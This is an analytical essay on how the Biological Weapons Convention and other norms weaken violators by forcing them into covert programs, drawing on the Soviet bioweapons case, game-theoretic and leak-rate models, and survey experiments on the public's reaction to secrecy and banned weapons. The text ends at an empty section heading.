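# How norms constrain violators by forcing them into secrecy

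## What it means for a norm to constrain those who break it

An international norm is a standard of acceptable conduct that states share, whether or not they have written it into law. People usually judge a norm by how many states obey it, but it may also affect the states that disobey. A government that breaks a rule and fears the consequences has to conceal what it is doing, and concealment makes the work harder. Biological weapons are the obvious case to study, because a nearly universal ban coexisted for two decades with a very large violation.

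In April 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A few months earlier, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of the country's own biological weapons program. The program came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and it became illegal when the treaty entered into force in 1975. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls it by far the largest such program ever. The norm against biological weapons did not stop the program, but Moscow kept it secret and admitted to it only in 1992, under American pressure.

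Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forced every bioweapons program that survived it or began after it into secrecy. In a published exchange about her book, Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), she argues that secrecy damages a program by impeding the flow of knowledge, worsening how the program is organized, and leaving bad science uncorrected. She concedes that most analysts will still count the secrecy against the treaty, since it makes programs harder to detect.

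### What the treaty forbids, and how little enforces it

The British draft of the BWC banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators took out both provisions, Leitenberg writes. The final treaty, as the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2025) sets out, requires its parties never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy or convert existing ones, and not to help anyone else obtain them. The treaty does not itself ban use. It reaffirms the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already banned it, and leaves defensive programs legal, as the Arms Control Association notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

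The ban on biological weapons covers types and quantities of organisms that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, complains that this makes the definition depend on whether the owner's lawyers can think of another excuse. That helps a violator, who needs a cover story, a false civilian or legal purpose for the program's sites, staff and purchases.

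The treaty has no provision for verification, meaning agreed measures, such as inspections, by which parties check that others comply. A state that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. No international organization runs the BWC, and the 2022 review conference raised its support unit from three staff to four. Membership has still reached 189 states. A working group has discussed verification since 2023, but procedural deadlock kept it from adopting a final substantive report in 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The next review conference is due by 2027. The lack of verification makes the treaty useful for studying norms, because any effect it had on the Soviet program came without inspections.

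### Covert programs and classified ones

Without inspectors, a violator mostly has to fear stigma, the disgrace that attaches to a known breach and the political or personal losses that follow. *Violating Normal* (Stevenson, Bragg and Polansky 2017) describes norms as guidance about conduct that is "liable to censure" even where no law forbids it. It adds that a record of compliance makes other states readier to cooperate on politics, trade and security. Exposure can therefore damage a government's cooperation with other states as well as its reputation.

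The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of secret program. The government acknowledges a classified program but keeps its contents secret, whereas it hides or denies the existence or real purpose of a covert program. Both use compartmentation, dividing the work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. But a classified program can advertise for staff and sign contracts with suppliers and universities in its own name. A covert program has to recruit and buy through a cover story, and anyone who sees through the story could expose the program.

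The American biological weapons program, which President Nixon ended in 1969, was closer to classified than covert. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), name the United States and Egypt as the only countries to have disclosed such a capability while they had it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that the American program could draw on scientists from MIT, Harvard and Cornell. The Soviet program after 1972 was covert. States keep weapons work classified with or without a norm, so only the difference between classified and covert can be attributed to a norm.

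### From exposure to a weaker program

The argument is that violators hide their programs to avoid the harm that exposure would bring them. Secrecy limits how large a program can grow, whom it can employ, how well its people cooperate and how anyone can use its product. The program therefore achieves less than an open one would have.

The evidence that violators hide because of the norm is fairly good. Cross and Carus, who are otherwise sceptical about how much norms explain, conclude that governments keep these programs secret because they fear the political consequences of a violation. Soviet conduct is consistent with this. Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents show Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the program while he was denying it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), when Kanatjan Alibekov, a colonel in the program,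 brought the foreign ministry the official reply to a 1990 American and British protest, a deputy minister told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true". It is harder to say how much of this lying came from fear of disgrace and how much from a wish to keep a military secret.

Secrecy limits a program's scale because each additional employee, building or purchase can give the program away. Formal models express this risk as a formula for the chance of a leak. Most biological weapons programs had fewer than 100 staff, according to Cross and Carus, and small covert programs are the hardest for intelligence services to find. But the Soviet program employed tens of thousands, so a large, closed state can evidently hide a great deal, at least for a while.

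A covert program needs people who will not talk, and they are often not the most capable candidates. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a dentist who ran one of the facilities in South Africa's program. He was loyal to the program's head but had no background in biological weapons.

Secrecy hinders cooperation, which scientists need because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and personal contact and never fully written down. A scientist who is stuck may have a colleague in another institute who has already solved the problem, but compartmentation can prevent either from learning that the other exists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) writes in the article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that clandestinity "imposes greater restrictions on knowledge diffusion". Zilinskas (2016) found in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy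 in Today's Russia* that even managers at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the Soviet program, lacked the clearance to learn of high-level decisions.

A government cannot threaten an enemy with a weapon that it denies having. Cross and Carus dismiss signalling and prestige as motives for biological weapons on roughly these grounds. They also find so little information about a Soviet doctrine for using the weapons in battle that they question whether one existed. But Zilinskas writes that the leadership ordered the defence ministry to work out strategy and tactics, and that the documents are still classified, so the lack of information may reflect secrecy rather than the absence of a doctrine.

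The last link in the argument, from restrictions to a weaker program, matters most and has the least secure support. Covertness "dramatically raises the financial cost of an illicit program" and harms its science, according to a passage of the book that Philip Egert quotes in Eden and colleagues' roundtable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence is the final twenty years of the Soviet program, when it was illegal and failed to produce weapons from genetically engineered agents despite enormous spending. But a program can fall well short of its aims and still be extremely dangerous. By 1990, Leitenberg writes, the Soviet program had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, and it had reserve plants that could together begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

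### Deterrence, constraint and displacement

A norm may deter some actors from trying the forbidden thing. It constrains those who try anyway if it makes them do worse at it. It may also displace the activity, which then continues out of sight, where fewer outsiders can check that it is safe.

People usually look for evidence that a norm deters violations, but deterrence is surprisingly hard to establish for biological weapons. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organized programs since the start of the twentieth century. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the BWC had entered into force. It has since fallen, and the American government's compliance report of April 2025 attributes offensive programs to two states, Russia and North Korea, with lesser suspicions about Iran and China. Cross and Carus attribute the decline mainly to low military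 utility, because states readily renounce weapons they do not much want. They add that norms have recently been challenged without any visible rise in the number of programs. This is a fair argument, but the low utility is itself partly due to the norm, since a state that has a biological weapon cannot admit to having it.

The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk is a concrete case behind the worry about displacement. Hymans observes in Eden and colleagues' roundtable that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the town. It would be too quick to blame the treaty, because the program was already secret when it had a fatal accident in 1937, 35 years before the BWC. Zilinskas describes how the deputy director of the program's main institute caught plague without knowing it, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all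 three died.

Constraint and displacement both come from secrecy, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. Secrecy that stops colleagues from sharing a useful technique can also stop a warning from reaching the local health authorities. Judging such a norm therefore requires comparing how much capability the secrecy removes with how much danger it adds. A norm would do more harm than good if it made violators only slightly less efficient and left an uninspected laboratory next to a city.

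Another reviewer in the roundtable, Alexander Montgomery, wonders whether outsiders should then let violators waste their money on weapons that will not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says no, partly because a program that nobody disturbs gets the continuity and stability it needs to succeed. If she is right, a norm constrains violators only while they fear discovery. A norm that nobody seemed ready to enforce would no longer deter violations or constrain violators.

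### Compared with what?

To establish that a norm constrained a covert program, researchers need to compare it with the same program run openly, with the same goals, money and scientists. Poor performance alone is not enough. Nobody can observe the open version, so researchers have to use substitutes, and the obvious ones raise some problems for the argument.

One possible comparison is with the American program. The United States ran it for almost three decades without having to deny that it existed, yet Egert's review in Eden and colleagues' roundtable notes that it never produced a weapon that fitted military doctrine or needs. If a program that could recruit at Harvard also had disappointing results, a good part of the Soviet program's poor results may have had nothing to do with secrecy. Another possible comparison is with the Soviet program before the BWC. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points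 out that by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one despite a twenty-year head start. She rightly takes this as a sign of how badly the program worked, but the BWC cannot have caused a shortfall that came before it. Comparing the Soviet program before and after 1972 does not settle much either, because the program also took on harder scientific aims at about that time.

Poor results could have several other explanations. The work may just be difficult. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts on Hear This Idea that American veterans she interviewed needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their agents. A program may also be a low priority. The American program had no one to secure steady political and financial support, so its projects stopped and started. A program with fewer than 100 staff may be small because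 no one in power cared about it.

The effects of bad management are harder to separate from those of secrecy. Stalin's purges removed many competent Soviet biologists, and in later decades the KGB and the Party kept representatives in every facility. South Africa's program was completely free of political and military control, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself. The Hear This Idea interviewer extends the objection to all the cases, suggesting that the regimes and cults willing to break a strong taboo may be the ones that run everything badly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that secrecy itself puts loyal people in charge over competent ones. Both claims could be true, and we can't tell from a handful of case histories how much each explains. She attributes success or failure to many factors acting together, which is sensible as history but doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

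Ordinary military secrecy is probably the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it works through the same compartments and clearances. The Soviet program began under a secret decree of 1928, when no treaty forbade a state to possess biological weapons. But in 1938, when Marshal Kliment Voroshilov declared that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a gas or bacteriological attack in kind, the civilian leadership thought this a gross indiscretion, Zilinskas writes, since Soviet propaganda held that only ruthless capitalist states possessed such weapons. The norm against using them was thus already giving Moscow a reason to hide, and a comparison that starts in 1972 would miss that effect.

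Whether the norm constrained a program also depends on what counts as success. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defines when a program has produced a biological weapon. She answers that she means a weapon able to cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition Iraq and South Africa failed and the Soviet Union succeeded, so the case that the norm constrained the Soviet program has to rest on how much further the program would have got if it had worked openly.

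## Models of why violators hide and what hiding costs

Researchers cannot observe how a covert program would have gone in the open, so theorists model what a violator gains and gives up by hiding. These models assume that a norm can matter to a state that breaks it. In 1986 the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued that a breach does not refute a norm the way a failed prediction counts against a scientific hypothesis. Drunk driving, for example, does not refute the law against it. To judge whether a norm has force, they looked at how violators explain themselves and how other states respond. In the 1990s Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald took a related approach to chemical and nuclear weapons. They argued that deterrence alone cannot explain why states so rarely use these weapons, and that a taboo against them also matters. On this view, a government that denies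 having a banned weapon shows that it expects others to reject its reasons for having one.

Concealment may also help preserve the norm. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) draws on mid-century sociologists who thought social rules survive partly because people cannot see how often others break them. Two of these sociologists, Moore and Tumin, wrote that a normative system "may suffer more from knowledge of violations than from the violations themselves". If so, secrecy is evidence that violators fear the norm, but little evidence of how many violators there are.

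But ordinary military secrecy is a rival explanation for why violators hide. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2024) lists two motives for covert action, avoiding retaliation by the target and avoiding disapproval from third parties. The two often occur together. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general reviewed MKULTRA, the agency's secret research into mind control, and warned that disclosure could provoke foreign intelligence services and turn American public opinion against the agency.

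Comparing two means to the same end can help separate the motives for secrecy. Congress prohibited the Reagan administration from arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but objected less to economic sanctions against Nicaragua's government, so the backlash was about the means. The comparison still doesn't show why a government hides its support for a rebel army, because an army also benefits from surprise. Denial is better evidence of a norm when the government is deceiving people who pose no military threat to it, such as its own voters or friendly states.

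### When an enforcer keeps a violation quiet

Carnegie and Carson's model is a game between three states. State A may break a rule, such as the ban on new nuclear arsenals. State E, the enforcer, can see what A does. State B learns of a violation only if E publishes the evidence. The game has four steps:

1. Chance determines how much A would gain from a violation, and A decides whether to commit one.
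2. If A does, chance determines how severely E can punish it, and E either publishes the evidence or hides it.
3. If E publishes, A can return to compliance and escape punishment, or it can carry on and pay a cost *e*, which covers sanctions and lost reputation.
4. B decides whether to break the rule as well.

All three states value compliance with the rule. A and B also gain some security from matching each other's weapons. E's payoff falls by a small amount *s* if it hides a violation, since someone may later expose the cover-up.

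Working backwards from the last step gives E's best choice. If A would give in under pressure, E publishes the evidence, A gives up its program and B has no reason to start one. E also publishes if B would comply whatever A did, because hiding the evidence would lower E's payoff by *s* and achieve nothing. E hides the violation only if A would carry on regardless and B would copy A if it knew. Publishing would then lead to a second violation, which would hurt E more than losing *s*.

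Exposure does not always punish violators, since A incurs *e* only if E publishes and A then refuses to back down. If a state's program is irreversible and its neighbours are nervous, the best-informed enforcer may prefer to say nothing. Carnegie and Carson conclude from declassified documents that American leaders withheld evidence about foreign nuclear programs in these circumstances. Public stigma may therefore be least reliable against the most determined violators.

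The result depends on B being uncertain. In the appendix, Carnegie and Carson solve a version in which everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. E never hides anything in that version, because B can work out what A has done. Secrecy has a drawback even in the uncertain version, since B may start to suspect violations that nobody has reported.

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why B might follow A in breaking the rule. B may feel threatened, or it may conclude that the norm is weaker than it had thought. But their model assumes that B loses the same amount by breaking the rule however many others comply. As they acknowledge in the appendix, this rules out any effect of the compliance rate. The mathematics therefore supports only the first reason, and the second rests on sociological argument. The model also assumes that a violator loses nothing by hiding, so it covers the losses from exposure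 but not those from concealment.

### A lawful option and an unlawful one

In Joseph and Malis's model, a leader wants some outcome abroad, such as the fall of a hostile government. The leader can take a public action that respects international norms, a covert action that violates them, both, or neither. Either action may be unworkable, and only the leader knows in advance whether it is. An audience, such as voters or foreign governments, wants to reward leaders who respect norms and punish those who don't. It sees the public action and the outcome, and may also see direct evidence of any covert action.

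Suppose that the audience gives the leader the benefit of the doubt unless such evidence appears. Covert action raises the chance of success from α₀ to α_c and costs the leader k_c. It also puts the audience's goodwill, worth β, at risk with probability λ. Covert action is then worthwhile if α_c − α₀ − k_c is greater than λβ. A leader with no scruples therefore abstains once the risk of exposure exceeds

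(α_c − α₀ − k_c) / β.

For one of their figures, Joseph and Malis assume that covert action raises the chance of success from 5% to 40%. They set the value of success at 1, the cost of covert action at 0.1 and the value of goodwill at 0.5. With these values, a 50% risk of exposure is enough to deter the leader. If goodwill were worth twice as much, a 25% risk would be enough. If it were worth less than 0.25, the leader would go ahead even if exposure were certain.

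A violator who keeps the risk of exposure very low can still be suspected. When exposure is unlikely, the audience learns little from the absence of direct evidence, so it draws conclusions from the outcome. If a government that a leader wanted to remove suddenly falls, and such governments rarely fall by chance, the audience will suspect the leader. The leader may respond with a public measure, privately known to be useless, that gives people an innocent explanation for the success.

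Joseph and Malis find this pattern in the CIA operation that overthrew President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. American officials expected many Latin Americans to blame the United States even without proof. The administration publicized shipping embargoes and protests through the Organization of American States, partly to disclaim responsibility for the coup, and afterwards cited its actions in that organization as an explanation for Arbenz's fall. Leaders can use such cover stories only some of the time, because an audience that expects them stops believing them.

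Hiding can thus burden a violator even when a leak is unlikely. The violator puts effort into ineffective public measures and cannot take credit for the covert ones that work. This burden is greater for using a banned weapon than for building one, because a secret stockpile has no visible result for an audience to explain. The burden also depends on having an audience that cares about the norm and can do something about a breach. Survey experiments offer some evidence on whether voters are such an audience.

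### Efficiency against security

A covert organization has to share information to work well and restrict it to stay hidden. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, distinguish external secrecy, which keeps information from foreign rivals, from internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues and superiors. External secrecy requires some internal secrecy, because spies and leakers can reveal only what they have access to. But organizational researchers broadly agree that internal openness helps innovation by spreading ideas and letting divisions compete and collaborate. Each new employee also increases how much work the organization can do, but raises the risk of exposure.

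A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how these trade-offs could limit a program's size. Suppose that each of n employees has the same small chance q of causing an exposing leak in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak over T years is

1 − (1 − q)^(nT).

If q is 1 in 100,000 and the program lasts ten years, the chance is about 10% for 1,000 staff and 95% for 30,000.

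Now suppose that output grows as √n, so that a program needs four times the staff to produce twice as much, and that exposure destroys all of its value. The expected output is then √n multiplied by the chance of no leak. Each additional person adds less output than the last but still raises the chance of a leak, so expected output is highest at 1/(2qT), or 5,000 people, where the chance of a leak is 39%. If an open version of the program would have employed 30,000 people, the hidden version's expected output is only about a quarter as large, because it would produce about 41% as much if it survived and has a 61% chance of surviving.

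If q is ten times lower, the best size rises to 50,000, but the chance of a leak at that size is still 39%. More discreet staff therefore weaken the constraint, because the violator does best to build a larger program at the same risk of exposure.

The damage from exposure matters just as much. If exposure destroys only a fifth of the program's value, adding staff always raises the expected result, because even a program that is certain to leak keeps 80% of its value. Under these assumptions, extra staff can lower the expected result only if exposure destroys at least about 69% of the value. Exposure could also do more damage than the program is worth, for instance if other states cut off trade. If the damage is twice the program's value, the best size falls to about 2,000 staff. The norm therefore limits the program's size only if the stigma is strong and leaks are reasonably likely.

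The same illustration suggests why violators accept so much compartmentation. If internal barriers make each employee ten times less likely to expose the program, it can be ten times larger at the same risk, which raises its maximum expected output by a factor of about 3.2. The barriers would be worth having even if they made a program of any given size 60% less productive. A covert program may therefore be very inefficient because its managers chose sensibly, and outsiders could easily mistake the inefficiency for incompetence.

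### How often people leak

All of this depends on q, and the best-known estimate of q comes from work on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed scandals to estimate the chance that a participant gives a secret away. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having come out by the time it did, and calculated the leak rate this implied. His formula differs slightly from the one above but gives nearly the same results when leaks are rare.

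For PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency over six years, which gave a rate of about 1 in 245,000 per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gave almost the same figure, with 6,700 staff over 25 years. Misleading forensic work at the FBI, with 500 staff over six years, gave about 1 in 4,100. The illustrative q of 1 in 100,000 is between these estimates. The table shows the formula's results for a ten-year program, on the assumption, as before, that exposure destroys all the program's value.

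| Chance of a leak per person per year | Leak with 1,000 staff | Leak with 30,000 staff | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 26% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 245,000 (Grimes, lowest) | 4% | 71% | about 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (illustration) | 10% | 95% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 4,100 (Grimes, highest) | 91% | over 99% | about 200 |

The best size differs by a factor of about 60 between the lowest and highest of the three estimates, so we cannot tell from them whether secrecy would limit a program of a few thousand people. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. But at his lowest leak rate, which he chose to favour the conspirators, a group of 1,000 has only a 4% chance of a leak in ten years. His conclusion is more convincing for the much larger groups he considers, such as the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965.

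Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticizes nearly every step of Grimes's estimate. All three scandals came to light, and nobody knows how many similar secrets never did, so the sample probably makes leaks look too common. Grimes also counted everyone in each institution, although far fewer people knew about the wrongdoing, and this makes each person look too discreet. He did so deliberately, to obtain a lower bound, but nobody can say whether this error outweighs the first, so his figure may not be a lower bound for secrets in general.

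Hagen's most useful point for covert weapons programs is that a secret can leak without being exposed. In 2006, years before Snowden, a telephone technician named Mark Klein described the NSA's access to private communications, and little happened. Snowden had documents to prove his claims. The Tuskegee study continued despite earlier protests and the publication of its results in medical journals. Many secret projects need to last only until they have served their purpose, and some can survive public suspicion if the government can still plausibly deny them. The q that matters to a violator is therefore the chance of a leak that other people believe and act on, which is lower than the chance that somebody talks.

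The formula also covers only leaks from inside, whereas foreign intelligence services may discover a covert program from outside. The original equation was wrong for groups whose size changes, and implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the conspirators died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) explains that the error did not affect the results for groups of constant size. The assumption that all employees are equally and independently likely to leak is probably a larger problem. A senior scientist who defects can expose the whole program, far more than a clerk who believes a cover story could reveal. The Soviet program's secrecy, despite its tens of thousands of employees, is less surprising if most of them knew only a small part of it.

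### When secrecy helps a project along

Secrecy may sometimes help a program as well as harm it. Secretive American agencies have produced some radical inventions, including reconnaissance satellites, and Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy was part of the reason. Their model has a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who decides whether to deploy it. A pilot study would improve the idea and show whether it works, but the study is controversial or may look wasteful. Whoever authorizes a step suffers the full political damage if things go wrong, and the other person suffers less.

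In an open institution, the researcher must ask the manager's permission to run the pilot. He would then answer for both the research and the eventual deployment, so he may refuse. In a secret institution, the researcher can run the pilot without telling him, bear the cost of that step herself, and tell him only if the results are good. Joseph and Poznansky call this cost-passing, and it can work even if the researcher and the manager want exactly the same things.

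Suppose, as a made-up example, that the pilot costs 3, deployment costs 5, and the person who did not authorize a step bears a fifth of its cost. The pilot has a 40% chance of success, and a successful product is worth 10 to each of them. The manager would expect 0.4 × (10 − 5) − 3 = −1 from authorizing both steps, so he refuses. If the researcher runs the pilot secretly, she expects 0.4 × (10 − 1) − 3 = 0.6, so she goes ahead. The manager then expects 0.4 × (10 − 5) − 0.6 = 1.4, which leaves him better off than if the pilot had never happened.

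More generally, suppose that the pilot costs k, deployment costs c, success is worth v, and the bystander's share of each cost is x. If both people face the same costs and the idea is too unpromising to deploy untested, the project goes ahead only if the pilot is secret when the chance of a successful pilot is between k/(v − xc) and k/(v − c). In the example, this range is 33% to 60%. The researcher drops the idea if the chance is lower, and the manager would approve the pilot openly if it is higher.

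Joseph and Poznansky then let the manager inspect the researcher's work at no cost and with perfect accuracy. He may still choose not to look, because if he finds research he could not defend, he has to shut it down and lose its possible benefit. If he remains ignorant, he bears only a bystander's share of the blame. In this "don't-ask-don't-tell equilibrium," as they call it, neither person would gain by changing course alone.

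The model predicts that secret research will produce more failures than open research, along with a few unusually important successes. Secrecy favours ideas whose effects are very uncertain, and ideas that promise a great deal but require research too controversial for a manager to approve. Because a researcher who works unobserved can invent her results, the manager needs someone who is untroubled by the research but would hate to see a bad product deployed, whom Joseph and Poznansky call an "unscrupulous patriot". This resembles Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that covert programs choose people for loyalty, although here the loyalty helps to keep the reports honest.

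MKULTRA, one of the two main cases, fits the model's account of how people behave. In 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, gave the project $300,000 that was exempt from financial controls. The chemist who ran it, Sidney Gottlieb, had LSD given to people without their knowledge. After one of them, Frank Olson, died, Dulles criticized Gottlieb in a letter, but investigators did not examine the whole project. Secrecy got the research past managers who might have stopped it. But after nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful. The case is good evidence that secrecy enables reckless research, but it doesn't show that such research produces useful results.

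CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, was a success. It began as an Air Force project, but the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade even mock-ups without his approval and refused to start a serious development program. The project's supporters then planned to cancel it publicly and restart it covertly under the CIA. Joseph and Poznansky treat the Air Force's refusal as a rough test of what would have happened without internal secrecy. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which changed American policymakers' minds about satellites, and few records survive from the crucial months that followed. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge that the period after Sputnik is effectively a separate case. It is therefore hard to tell how much secrecy helped the program survive and how much Sputnik did.

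Their argument conflicts with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's mainly over how secrecy affects the work. In the model, a hidden pilot puts a greater personal burden on the researcher than an open one, but she learns just as much from it. This simplification is reasonable for a small team testing a new idea, but much less so for an organization trying to turn a laboratory result into a reliable weapon, which takes many kinds of expertise and a lot of repetition. Joseph and Poznansky themselves say that secrecy is most valuable early on, and that even secretive agencies may share information widely as a project matures.

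Such sharing is easier in a classified program than in a covert one. Lockheed, for example, won the original satellite contract after the Air Force sought bids from cleared companies. A covert program may also have no cautious manager to get around. If a country's leaders ordered the program, as the Soviet leadership did, it doesn't need secrecy to win their approval, although secrecy could still protect an unorthodox idea at lower levels.

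Secrecy is therefore most likely to help a project that is small, new and blocked by a manager who fears blame, and most likely to hurt one that must grow, last for years and combine the knowledge of many people. In the leak illustration, a team of 20 has only a 0.2% chance of exposure in ten years, so a norm that works through exposure would do little to stop the team from testing a forbidden idea. But the norm could seriously hamper the thousands of people who might be needed to put the idea to use.

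## Experiments on the price of exposure and the effect of secrecy on research

A norm weakens violators only if exposure harms them and secrecy slows their work. Researchers have tested whether each condition holds, though not inside weapons programs. Political scientists have used surveys to see how people react to secret operations, banned weapons and implausible denials. Economists have studied what happened to research when governments, wars or companies cut inventors off from each other's results.

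### Secrecy matters less than success

Americans tell pollsters that they dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, more Americans supported military action than covert action. They may object to the secrecy, but they may also doubt that covert operations work, or suspect that the methods are unsavoury. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick tried to isolate the objection to secrecy with three survey experiments in November 2018, each on a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults.

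Each respondent read about two imaginary crises abroad, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The American government intervened in both. In one crisis it informed the public, and in the other it kept the operation "completely secret from the American public". Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded, which Myrick had also decided at random.

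| Experiment | Effect of secrecy, outcome unknown | Effect of secrecy, outcome known | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of intervention also varied | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some respondents told that over 80% of the public opposed interference | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

In all of Myrick's statistical models, success mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy. People minded secrecy more when it had no military purpose, but they still cared more about the result. She found no good evidence that they minded secrecy more when troops were involved or when most of the public opposed the intervention. When she repeated the first experiment on another 1,000 people and asked for their opinion only once, after they knew the outcome, secrecy mattered even less.

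We can put these ratios into Joseph and Malis's formula for when a leader will risk covert action. If a leader cares only about approval, the goodwill lost by exposure is worth between 0.15 and 0.4 of a success. With the other values in their example, a leader at the low end would go ahead even if exposure were certain, and one at the high end would hold back only if the risk of exposure were above about 63%. This calculation is crude because leaders want success for other reasons too, but it suggests that voters' dislike of secrecy is a weak deterrent.

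Myrick compared a hidden intervention with the same intervention done openly, so she measured only the penalty for hiding it. If a government were caught with a secret biological weapon, voters could also punish it for having the weapon, so her results do not show that they would forgive such a program.

### A banned weapon is harder to forgive

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) measured how much the choice of weapon matters. In January 2023 they recruited 1,046 American adults online, using quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia, and that the American military was considering a strike on an enemy arms factory. In this conjoint experiment, the strikes varied at random in the country attacked, the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"),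 so that the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, chose one from each pair and rated all 20 from 1 to 5.

With the other features held constant, approval was 0.76 points lower for biological weapons than for conventional ones. The drop was 0.73 points for chemical weapons, 0.91 for nuclear weapons and only 0.24 for cluster munitions. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval by 0.18 points, about a quarter of the drop for biological weapons. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points.

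Better odds of success also raised approval less for a biological strike (about 0.09 points) than for a conventional one (0.27 points). Myrick's respondents largely forgave secrecy when an operation worked, but people seem much less willing to forgive the use of a biological weapon when it works. This is better evidence that violators have something to fear, because it concerns the use of a forbidden weapon itself.

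Some of the aversion could be fear of retaliation. Allison and colleagues doubt this, because respondents expected a counterattack almost as often after a conventional strike (87.1%) as after a chemical one (87.6%). But the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and respondents might reasonably have expected a worse response to nerve gas than to ordinary bombs. The descriptions of casualties were also vague enough for respondents to imagine more suffering from some weapons than from others.

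The larger limitation is that respondents judged their own government's open use of a weapon, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to a stockpile that nobody had used, or to a foreign government that had lied about one. Earlier experiments also found weaker weapon taboos. In 2013 Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans often preferred a nuclear strike if it was more likely to work than a conventional one. In the 2023 experiment, respondents who faced a choice between a non-nuclear strike and a nuclear strike with better odds picked the non-nuclear one 76% of the time. Allison and colleagues suggest that the wider choice of weapons and the nuclear-armed opponents may explain part of the difference.

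### People who hide their views

Surveys can exaggerate the strength of a norm if respondents give the answer they think is acceptable. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) used list experiments to deal with this problem in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*. In a typical list experiment, one randomly chosen group sees a few harmless statements, and another sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any particular statement. In a hypothetical case where the two groups' averages were 2.0 and 2.25, about 25% of people would agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can then compare this share with the share who admit to that view when asked directly.

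In three such experiments, Blair and colleagues found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misreport their views on the use of chemical weapons when asked directly. In a summary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they estimated that about 10% of Americans openly support using these weapons in war and about another 15% support it secretly.

The hidden support is evidence for the first step of the argument, since it shows people concealing their disagreement with a norm even when they face little punishment for their survey answers. But it also means that direct questions overstate the disapproval a violator would face, and Allison and colleagues' ratings may overstate it too. A list experiment estimates only a share of the population and cannot identify the individuals who are hiding their views. Hiding an opinion also takes a respondent no effort or money, whereas a government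 has to build a cover story and pay for it.

Blair and colleagues also compare Germany in the First World War with Syria a century later. Germany openly admitted using poison gas and argued that it was more humane than other weapons. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, authorized chemical attacks on his own people while calling the use of such weapons "despicable" in an interview. By Assad's time, a government could no longer expect to publicly defend using gas.

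### What a denial is worth

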